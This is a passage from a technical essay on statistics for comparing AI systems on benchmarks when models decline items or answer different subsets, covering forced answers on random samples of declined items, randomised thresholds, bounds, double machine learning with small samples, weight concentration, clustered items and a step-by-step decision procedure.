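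Overlap is likely to hold for some items and fail for others. Moon ran four models five times each on 100 questions, with random sampling switched on. One model made the same decision about whether to answer in all five runs on 45% of the questions, and the others did so on 67% to 82%. Many questions therefore have a real chance of being either answered or declined. With sampling switched off, a model makes the same decision every time, so overlap fails for each question it declines. Overlap also fails for questions on a topic the model always refuses, such as dangerous pathogens. Where overlap fails, an evaluator can leave that kind of item out of the target or report bounds.

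If some test questions and their answers were in a model's training data, the model may answer the ones it memorised and decline the rest. Its answers are then weak evidence of how it would do on the declined questions or on new ones. Moon checked for this by removing 86 questions that overlapped with the models' published post-training data, and the main conclusions did not change. Outsiders cannot make that check for most commercial models.

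Some declines are correct answers rather than missing scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of BBQ, a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is the correct answer to many questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline underspecified or unanswerable questions. An unanswerable question has no correct forced answer, so forced accuracy is not a sensible target for it.

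It can also be unclear whether a model declined. For one reasoning model in Moon's study, a language-model grader classed 20% of replies as declines, while a rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure" found only 1%. An evaluator should decide what counts as a decline before estimating π, because every estimate depends on that definition.

### Forcing answers on a random share

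The most reliable remedy is to require answers to a random sample of the declined items. Suppose the evaluator does this for 20 of A's 70 declined items. On average, 16/70 = 22.9% of the forced answers will be right, so the estimate for A is (114 + 0.229 × 70)/200 = 0.650. The standard error for this list of 200 items is about 0.028. The gap of −0.125 then has a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to −0.07, so 20 extra answers are enough to show that B is better.

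This estimate needs no item features and no assumption about why A declined, because the only unknown scores are those of the declined items, and the evaluator has a random sample of those scores.

Choe and colleagues propose a similar policy, under which regulators could require vendors to reveal the system's hidden answer on at least an agreed share of the cases it declines, without having to hand over the system itself. They say a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot found 16 incidents in which the software handed control back to the driver moments before a crash. Such handovers would make safety figures look better if the figures cover only the time when the software is in control.

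The vendor should also mark which answers were forced. If it mixed the 20 forced answers with A's voluntary ones, overlap would hold, but the evaluator would again have to assume ignorable selection. Adjusting for difficulty would then give A about 0.744 instead of 0.650.

On Kumaran and colleagues' questions, the method would need far fewer forced answers than they collected. Suppose an evaluator had only the run in which the models could decline, and then forced answers to 100 of the 566 questions GPT-4o declined and 100 of the 272 Gemma declined. The estimate of GPT-4o's lead in forced accuracy would average 8.6 points, with a margin of error of about 5.4 points. GPT-4o leads by 12.0 points in accuracy on answered questions, but trails by 11.6 points when right answers are counted over all questions.

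That calculation again assumes that a model gives the same answers voluntarily as it does when forced, which may not be true. When GPT-4o was allowed to decline, its preferred option among the four matched its forced choice in only 82% of cases. In Moon's study, voluntary answers were about 2 to 4 points less accurate than forced answers to the same questions, although the intervals included zero. An evaluator can check for such differences by also forcing answers to a few items that the model answered voluntarily.

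Forced answers are harder to obtain for safety refusals, because a model that refuses dangerous requests will often refuse them regardless of the prompt. A version of the model without the safeguards might answer, but its score would measure a different system.

### Random thresholds and bounds

An operator who controls the rule for declining can randomise it instead. Suppose the system shows an answer only when its confidence c exceeds a threshold T. If the operator draws T uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for each item, the system answers with probability c, and an answer with a confidence of 0.25 gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4. The operator must record c, and should set T to zero for a small random share of items so that no weight becomes extreme.

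Writing the threshold into the prompt is much less dependable. GPT-4o declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but in Moon's models, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share of items declined by less than one percentage point when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply. Adding that offer had raised the share from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. Randomizing the threshold in the prompt would therefore have created almost no random variation in which items these models answered.

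If nobody can force an answer or change the rule, the honest option is to report bounds. In *AA-Omniscience*, the two models that attempted the fewest questions attempted 42% and 65% of them, so the possible ranges for their forced accuracy are 58 and 35 points wide. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemma could be anywhere from −38.8 to +45.0 points.

Two modest assumptions narrow that range considerably. With four options, a forced guess should be right at least 25% of the time, and a model is unlikely to do better on questions it declined than on those it answered. GPT-4o's forced accuracy would then be between 44.2% and 69.1%, and Gemma's between 48.4% and 57.1%. The gap (GPT-4o minus Gemma) would be between −13 and +21 points. This range includes the measured gap of 8.6 points, but it also includes zero, so it still does not show which model is better.

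### Agents that choose their tasks

An agent that picks jobs from a list creates the same problem, but it may also try the first steps of a task before abandoning it. Its decision to decline then depends on the partial attempt as well as on the task description. The evaluator should count an abandoned task as a failure if the agent used up the time a user would have paid for, and as a decline only if it stopped before using much of that time.

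A shared budget is harder to handle, because an agent with ten hours for 50 tasks will have a score on each task that depends on how much time it spent on the others. A task then has no single potential score, and forced accuracy is undefined until the evaluator fixes a budget for each task. The evaluator can then have the agent attempt a random sample of the tasks it skipped and proceed as with declined questions. If choosing profitable work is part of the agent's job, as it would be for an agent paid per completed task, total earnings under the shared budget measure usefulness directly and need no adjustment.

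## When there are too few items

A small benchmark can make an adjusted comparison unreliable in three ways. The estimated gap between systems may be too imprecise to interpret, the nuisance models may have too little training data, or a few items may receive most of the weight. Adding more items of the same sort reduces imprecision, but it doesn't always solve the other two problems.

### The standard error of the gap

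The full-list gap in the running example weights the gaps on easy and hard items equally. If we fix the number of easy and hard items each system answered, only the scores are uncertain. If an answer is right with probability p, its score has variance p(1 − p), and an average of n such scores has variance p(1 − p)/n.

| Items | A's variance | B's variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.09/80 = 0.0011 | 0.0475/20 = 0.0024 | 0.0035 |
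| Hard | 0.24/40 = 0.0060 | 0.24/60 = 0.0040 | 0.0100 |

Each gap has a weight of one half, so it contributes a quarter of its variance to the total: (0.0035 + 0.0100)/4 = 0.0034. The square root is the standard error, 0.058. With 40 items in the same proportions, every count is a fifth as large, so the variance is five times as large and the standard error is 0.130. The 95% interval around −0.125 widens from (−0.24, −0.01) to (−0.38, +0.13).

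If the true gap is −0.125, a 200-item comparison of this kind has about a 58% chance of a statistically significant result, and a 40-item one has about a 16% chance. Raising the chance to 80% requires a standard error of 0.125/2.8 = 0.045, which takes about 340 items. For a true gap of 0.05, an 80% chance would require about 2,100 items at similar success rates.

Part of this imprecision comes from splitting the items between the systems. If both systems ran on all 40 items, the standard error would be about 0.088. Splitting the 40 items gives as much information as running both systems on about 18, assuming the systems' answers are unrelated once difficulty is known.

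With so few items, the estimated standard error is unreliable. B answers only four easy items in the 40-item version, and it gets all four right 81% of the time. When it does, the formula estimates zero variance for B's average on easy items and typically gives a standard error near 0.118 instead of 0.130. A common fix is to add one right and one wrong answer to each group before computing its variance, which makes the interval somewhat too wide here.

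Adjusting for difficulty still helps when the benchmark is small. With 40 items, the raw gap has a standard error of 0.134, about the same as the adjusted gap, but it also has a bias of 0.171. Its typical total error is 0.22, compared with 0.13 after adjustment.

### Bias that more items do not remove

Simple averages were enough for a feature with two values, but text embeddings or dozens of features require a learner. The theory behind the confidence interval assumes that the product of the learner's errors in ℓ and m is small compared with 1/√n. This condition describes large samples and doesn't specify how small the product must be for a benchmark of 200 items.

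In the earlier example, the learner captures only half the difference between easy and hard items. Its errors in m and ℓ are each about 0.1, so their product is about 0.01, while 1/√n is 0.071 for 200 items and 0.014 for 5,000. The residual-on-residual estimate is biased by 0.053 in A's favour, however many items there are.

| Items | Standard error | Bias divided by standard error | Actual coverage of a 95% interval |
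|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.144 | 0.4 | 93% |
| 200 | 0.065 | 0.8 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.029 | 1.8 | 55% |
| 5,000 | 0.013 | 4.1 | under 2% |

At 40 items the interval is so wide that the bias hardly matters. At 5,000 items the interval is narrow and almost always wrong.

A learner that suits the data would lose less of the difference as the benchmark grew, so the bias would shrink. The bias persists if the learner cannot represent the true function or the recorded features are too crude. In *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Hansen and colleagues (2024) simulated household savings data with a true effect of $6,000 and a non-linear influence of the household features. Double machine learning with plain linear regression as the learner underestimated the effect by roughly $2,500 to $2,900 at every sample size. Its confidence intervals contained the true effect in 93% of samples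 of 200 households, 91% of samples of 1,600, 59% of samples of 9,915 and none of the samples of 99,150.

A small coding choice can have the same effect. Habibnia, Maasoumi and Shah (2026), in *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data*, simulated banks over 20 quarters, with an outcome that depended on the square of a bank characteristic. The true effect was 0.2. When the analysis squared the characteristic and then subtracted each bank's average, the estimates averaged 0.203 with 91 banks and 0.198 with 364. Subtracting the average before squaring gave average estimates of 0.602 and 0.597. The larger sample roughly halved the spread of these incorrect estimates but left their bias at 0.40.

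The residual-on-residual estimator also requires the squared error in the selection model to be small compared with 1/√n, because of the squared term in the earlier bias formula. *Rate doubly robust estimation for weighted average treatment effects* (Wang, Liu and Yang, 2025) shows this for overlap-weighted targets.

### Small training sets and random splits

Cross-fitting trains each model on only part of the data. With 40 items, each model trains on 32 items if there are five folds and 20 if there are two. B has only four easy items, and in about 11% of random two-way splits, all four land in the same half. The model trained on the other half then estimates a zero probability that an easy item goes to B, so the inverse weights on B's easy items are undefined. With five folds, the chance that all four land in one fold is only 0.4%.

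Less extreme splits still change the weights. Suppose a fold contains four of the 20 easy items. If one of the four went to B, then 3 of the remaining 16 did, so the model estimates B's probability as 0.19 and gives that item a weight of 5.3. If two of the four went to B, the estimate is 2/16 and each of those items gets a weight of 8. The correct weight is 5. The same item can count 1.5 times as much in one split as in another.

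*Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) describes this variation across fold assignments as a drawback of cross-fitting. It also examines double cross-fitting, which trains the score model and the selection model on separate folds. In the paper's application, estimates from single splits varied more under double cross-fitting, but averaging over 100 splits brought the estimates into line with those from the other methods.

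Splitting the data into more parts can be worthwhile even though it leaves less for training each model. *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model* (2025) estimates nuisance functions that depend on other nuisance functions, and trains each layer on separate data. For one of its targets, this lowered the typical error from 0.157 to 0.134 with 1,000 observations and from 0.073 to 0.033 with 10,000.

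Taking the median over repeated splits, as described earlier, protects against an unlucky one. If five splits give −0.14, −0.13, −0.12, −0.11 and +0.60, the mean is +0.02 and the median is −0.12. The standard error should reflect the disagreement. If split r gives the estimate θ̂_r with standard error s_r, and θ̃ is the median estimate, the usual variance is the median over splits of

s_r² + (θ̂_r − θ̃)².

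Repeating the splits removes only the randomness in how the items are divided. Every split uses the same items, so a hundred splits contain no more information about the two systems than one does, and any bias shared by their estimates remains.

### Simulations with small samples

None of the following simulations uses benchmark data, and their outcomes are mostly continuous quantities, such as savings or growth rates, rather than right-or-wrong scores. They are still evidence of what can go wrong at these sample sizes.

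Wang and colleagues generated data with ten features under five combinations of assignment rule and treatment effect. They ran 500 repetitions at each of four sample sizes from 100 to 4,000, with five folds and ten random splits. At 100 observations, taking the mean over splits often gave large errors, which they attribute to unstable splits with only 80 training observations. Taking the median remained stable and gave the most accurate coverage. At 400 observations both methods were stable, but intervals for the average effect over the whole population contained the true value too rarely in two of the five combinations, likely because some estimated selection probabilities were extreme.

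The same study compared ordinary linear and logistic regression with an ensemble that also included interactions, the lasso and boosted trees. At 100 and 400 observations, ordinary regression generally had larger bias and error. A simple model is therefore not automatically safer in a small sample, particularly if it has ten features to fit and assumes the wrong form for the relationship.

How researchers combine folds and splits can matter even in a large dataset. Wang and colleagues analysed real savings data from 9,915 households, splitting the data 100 times. Their estimate of the average effect ranged from $6,918 to $7,672, depending on whether they pooled or averaged the folds and whether they took the mean or the median over splits. That $754 difference is more than half the standard error of about $1,220.

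Ahrens, Hansen and colleagues tested how individual learners behave in small samples. They drew 1,000 samples of each size from the same household data and measured how far the average estimate lay from the full-sample estimate. Most full-sample estimates were between about $5,700 and $8,000. The last two rows use stacking, which combines the predictions of several learners, weighting each by how well it predicts.

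| Learner | 200 households | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 963 | −151 | −162 | 32 |
| Lasso with spline features | 298 | −344 | −552 | −240 |
| Boosted trees, lightly regularised | 772 | −25 | 71 | 113 |
| Random forest, lightly regularised | 1,853 | 618 | 260 | 96 |
| Random forest, heavily regularised | 9,987 | 4,270 | 1,920 | 925 |
| Neural network | 8,892 | 7,481 | 5,653 | 2,224 |
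| Stacking, 10 folds | 1,355 | 342 | 34 | 44 |
| Stacking, 2 folds | 1,842 | 1,078 | 61 | 283 |

With 200 households, the estimates from the neural network and the heavily regularised forest were off by more than the size of the effect. Both models probably learned too little about the features to remove their influence, like the learner that loses half the difference in difficulty. With 400 households, using ten folds rather than two reduced the bias of stacking by about two thirds, because each model trained on 360 households instead of 200.

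The stacking rows use short-stacking, which sets the weights from the cross-fitted predictions. Conventional stacking divides each training set again to choose the weights, so with two outer folds and five inner ones, each learner would train on only 80 of 200 households. Ahrens, Hansen and colleagues found that short-stacking did better than conventional stacking in small samples.

Confidence intervals from such small samples can have good coverage and still be of little practical use. In the simulation with a true effect of $6,000, the intervals from short-stacking with two folds contained the true effect in 93% of non-linear samples of 200. But the estimates had a standard deviation of about $10,000, so the typical interval included both a large negative effect and an effect several times the true size.

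Habibnia and colleagues ran the simulation closest to a small benchmark, with 91 banks, six features and random forests. Terminal-Bench, for comparison, has 89 items. Their two estimators are the residual-on-residual estimator, applied to each bank's change in growth, and a doubly robust estimator of the average effect on the treated banks. They ran 400 repetitions with ten splits each and took the median.

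| Estimator | Coverage, good overlap | Coverage, weaker overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-on-residual | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| Doubly robust | 95.5% | 89.5% |
| Doubly robust, true nuisance functions | – | 88.8% |

The residual-on-residual intervals were slightly too narrow under both conditions. The doubly robust intervals got worse when overlap weakened, even when the researchers supplied the true nuisance functions. Better learners could not have solved that problem, which came mostly from the weights.

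Resampling the data does not seem to fix poor confidence intervals either. *Analytical and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals of Double Machine Learning* (2026) compared the usual intervals with bootstrap intervals, which repeat the analysis on resampled datasets, and found no clear difference in coverage. Coverage also did not necessarily improve when the sample grew from 1,000 to 3,000 observations.

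### A few items with large weights

The effective number of items, (Σw)²/Σw², shows how uneven the weights are. A's weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 on its 80 easy items and 1/0.4 = 2.5 on its 40 hard ones. They sum to 200 and their squares sum to 375, so the effective number is 40,000/375 = 107 out of 120. B's weights are 5 on its 20 easy items and 1.67 on its 60 hard ones, so its effective number is 40,000/667 = 60 out of 80.

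The effective number of items is calculated from the weights as if all scores were equally noisy, so it doesn't measure the precision of the estimate. B's average has a standard error of 0.040, given the numbers of easy and hard items. If B had answered 40 of each, its effective number would rise to the full 80, but its standard error would be slightly larger, at 0.042. Scores vary more on hard items, so B's extra hard items made its average more precise.

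A very low effective number is a reliable warning, though. Suppose again that B answered only one easy item and A answered the other 99. That one item has a weight of 100 and represents half the benchmark, so B's effective number falls from 61 items to about 4.

Concentrated weights also make the estimated standard error too small. The usual formula measures noise by how far each residual lies from the weighted average residual. An item with a large weight pulls that average towards its own residual, so the formula underestimates that item's noise. Habibnia and colleagues calculate that, for fixed weights, if one item carries a share a of the weight, the rest is spread thinly over many items and all residuals are equally noisy, the estimated variance is on average (1 − a)² times the true one. With half the weight on one item, the estimated standard error is about half what it should be.

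In their simulation, the effective number of comparison banks fell from 48 under good overlap to 9 under weaker overlap, which helps explain the poor coverage. Their real data on US bank regulation were more extreme. With one type of lasso, a single bank typically carried about 87% of the weight among the 71 comparison banks. With linear and logistic regression, the doubly robust estimate had a standard deviation of 0.016 across splits, while the typical standard error reported within a split was 0.004. An analyst who ran only one split would have seen a seemingly precise estimate with no sign of the instability.

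### Trimming and clipping

Trimming drops items whose selection probabilities are close to 0 or 1, which changes the quantity being estimated. In the case with one easy item for B, m is 0.99 on easy items, so keeping only items with m between 0.1 and 0.9 removes the whole easy half of the benchmark. The estimated gap moves from −0.125 (standard error 0.12) to −0.20 (standard error 0.10). The result goes from inconclusive to barely significant, but it now applies only to hard items.

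An evaluator who trims items should describe the remaining ones in terms readers can recognise, such as "hard items", and not only by their probabilities. The evaluator should also fix the cut-off before anyone looks at the gap, because the estimate can change sign as the cut-off moves, as it did in the comparison of AI-written pull requests described earlier. On a leaderboard, trimming would leave each pair of systems with a different set of items, so the results for different pairs would not be comparable.

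A sharp cut-off also makes the estimate sensitive to small nuisance errors, because a small error in the estimated m can move an item from full weight to none. Wang and colleagues list sharp trimming as lacking even the weaker form of double robustness, in which both nuisance errors must shrink fast enough. Smooth trimming, which lowers the weight gradually near the cut-off, has this weaker form, and so do the overlap weights m(1 − m). When overlap is weak, the residual-on-residual estimator is therefore usually a better choice than a trimmed average.

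Clipping limits the weights but keeps all the items, so the target is still the full list. If the evaluator treats B's selection probability of 0.01 on easy items as 0.05, the largest weight falls from 100 to 20. On average, the doubly robust formula then corrects only a fifth of any error in the score model's predictions for B on easy items, and the rest stays in the estimate. Habibnia and colleagues write that clipping "cannot create comparable controls".

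### Items that share a source

A system's results on questions about the same passage, or on bugs from the same software project, tend to be positively correlated. Suppose the 200 items come from 40 passages with five questions each, and all the questions on a passage went to the same system. If the contributions to the gap from any two questions on the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be if the items were independent, so the 200 items give about as much precision as 91 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.058 to 0.086, and the 95% interval becomes −0.29 to +0.04.

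The penalty depends on how the items were assigned. If each passage's questions were divided between A and B, an unusually hard passage would lower both systems' scores, and much of its effect would cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Summing the contributions within each passage before computing the variance, as described earlier, handles both cases.

The folds must also keep all items from the same passage together. Habibnia and colleagues split their 1,820 quarterly records by bank, so each of the 91 banks falls entirely within one fold. *Cross-Fitted Survey-Weighted TMLE with Design-Based Variance for Causal Machine Learning* (2026) tested cross-fitting on simulated surveys with clustered respondents, using an estimator closely related to the doubly robust one. With realistic combinations of learners, coverage was about 93% to 95% with cross-fitting and 89% to 91% without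 it. In its large-sample test, coverage without cross-fitting worsened as the number of clusters grew.

The calculation stops working when there are too few clusters. A benchmark with 200 questions from ten passages has only ten independent units for estimating a standard error, and splitting the passages into five folds would leave eight for training each time.

### Borrowing from other systems

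A score model can use older systems' results on the same items, which are often complete. Because the predictions come from outside the comparison, the evaluator does not have to hold back any of the 40 items to train the model. The simplest version predicts A's score on an item from the share of older systems that solved it. A logistic regression with an intercept and one slope can adjust this prediction to A's general level. With 40 items, the evaluator can fit these two parameters far more reliably than a neural network.

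If the outside predictions explained 30% of the variation in scores that difficulty does not explain, the standard error with 40 items would fall from 0.130 to 0.109, the same as with 57 items and no outside predictions. The gain will be smaller for systems that behave unlike their predecessors. When the selection probabilities are known, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

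Other systems' scores cannot show how items were divided between A and B, so the assignment model still has to come from the items themselves, from documentation or from a larger log. If a router has assigned thousands of other tasks under the same rules, those tasks can train the model of m(X), even if nobody graded them.

### Testing the method on the benchmark's own items

An evaluator can also check the adjustment using a third system, C, that has complete results. The evaluator treats C's scores on A's items as if they were A's, and its scores on B's items as if they were B's. The true gap is zero because C is being compared with itself. If C solves 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, its raw gap in the running example is 0.733 − 0.525 = 0.208, and adjusting for difficulty should bring it close to zero.

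This check can detect some missing features. In the first section's example, the hard items were a hidden mix of moderately hard and very hard ones. A system that solves 80% of the moderately hard items and 30% of the very hard ones would score 0.40 on A's hard items and 0.60 on B's. Its gap on hard items would be −0.20 instead of zero, which would show that A's hard items were harder. An evaluator can repeat the check with many systems, excluding each system's results from any difficulty feature used to adjust its own scores. The check cannot detect selection based on something specific to A or B, such as when a developer deletes A's failures.

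The evaluator can test the whole procedure in a simulation, using two other systems with complete results so that the true gap between them is known. Each run randomly assigns each item to one of the two systems with the estimated probabilities m(X), hides the remaining scores and applies the planned analysis. Several hundred runs show the bias and spread of the estimates and the share of intervals that contain the true gap. Wang and colleagues note that with 500 runs, coverage between 93% and 97% is indistinguishable from 95%.

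The simulation is only as realistic as its assignment model. If the true probabilities are more extreme than the estimates, the real comparison will perform worse than the simulated one. Ahrens, Hansen and colleagues guarded against a related problem by simulating from both a linear and a non-linear model of their data, so that no single learner had the advantage in every test. An evaluator who has to invent scores because no other system has complete results should also simulate from both kinds of model.

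### A decision procedure

The numerical thresholds below are rules of thumb, not results from the theory.

1. Find out the selection probabilities, or create known ones by running the systems on a random share of the missing items. Even a few dozen new answers may be worth more than a better model of the old ones.
2. Before looking at the gap, count each system's answers to each kind of item and the number of independent sources. Estimate the standard error from these counts. If the smallest gap that would matter to a reader is less than 2.8 standard errors, the benchmark has less than an 80% chance of detecting it. Below about two standard errors, it will probably miss it.
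3. With fewer than a few hundred items, adjust for two to five coarse groups of items and not for dozens of features. Each system should have at least ten answers in each group. Finer groups soon become empty: if B's four easy items in the 40-item version were spread at random over four equally common topics, at least one topic would have none 91% of the time.
4. Use other systems' results to predict scores within those groups.
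5. If a learner still has to train on the compared items, use ten folds with both systems in each, keep related items together, and take the median over at least 20 splits. Report the spread across splits.
6. Check the weights. If no item carries more than 10% of a system's total weight, concentration should make the standard error at most about a tenth too small when scores are equally noisy. Each of B's easy items carries 2.5% with 200 items and 12.5% with 40.
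7. Run the self-comparison check and the simulation. Simulated coverage below 90% means that the planned interval is not fit to publish.
8. Decline to rank the systems if the interval for the gap includes zero, if the leader changes between reasonable groupings or learners, or if the checks in steps 6 and 7 fail.

The 200-item example passes the tests on counts and weights, and its interval just excludes zero. The 40-item version fails both tests, and its interval runs from −0.38 to +0.13. An evaluator with those 40 items should publish the interval and the counts without naming a winner. The evaluator also shouldn't call the systems equal, because the interval includes a 38-point advantage for B.
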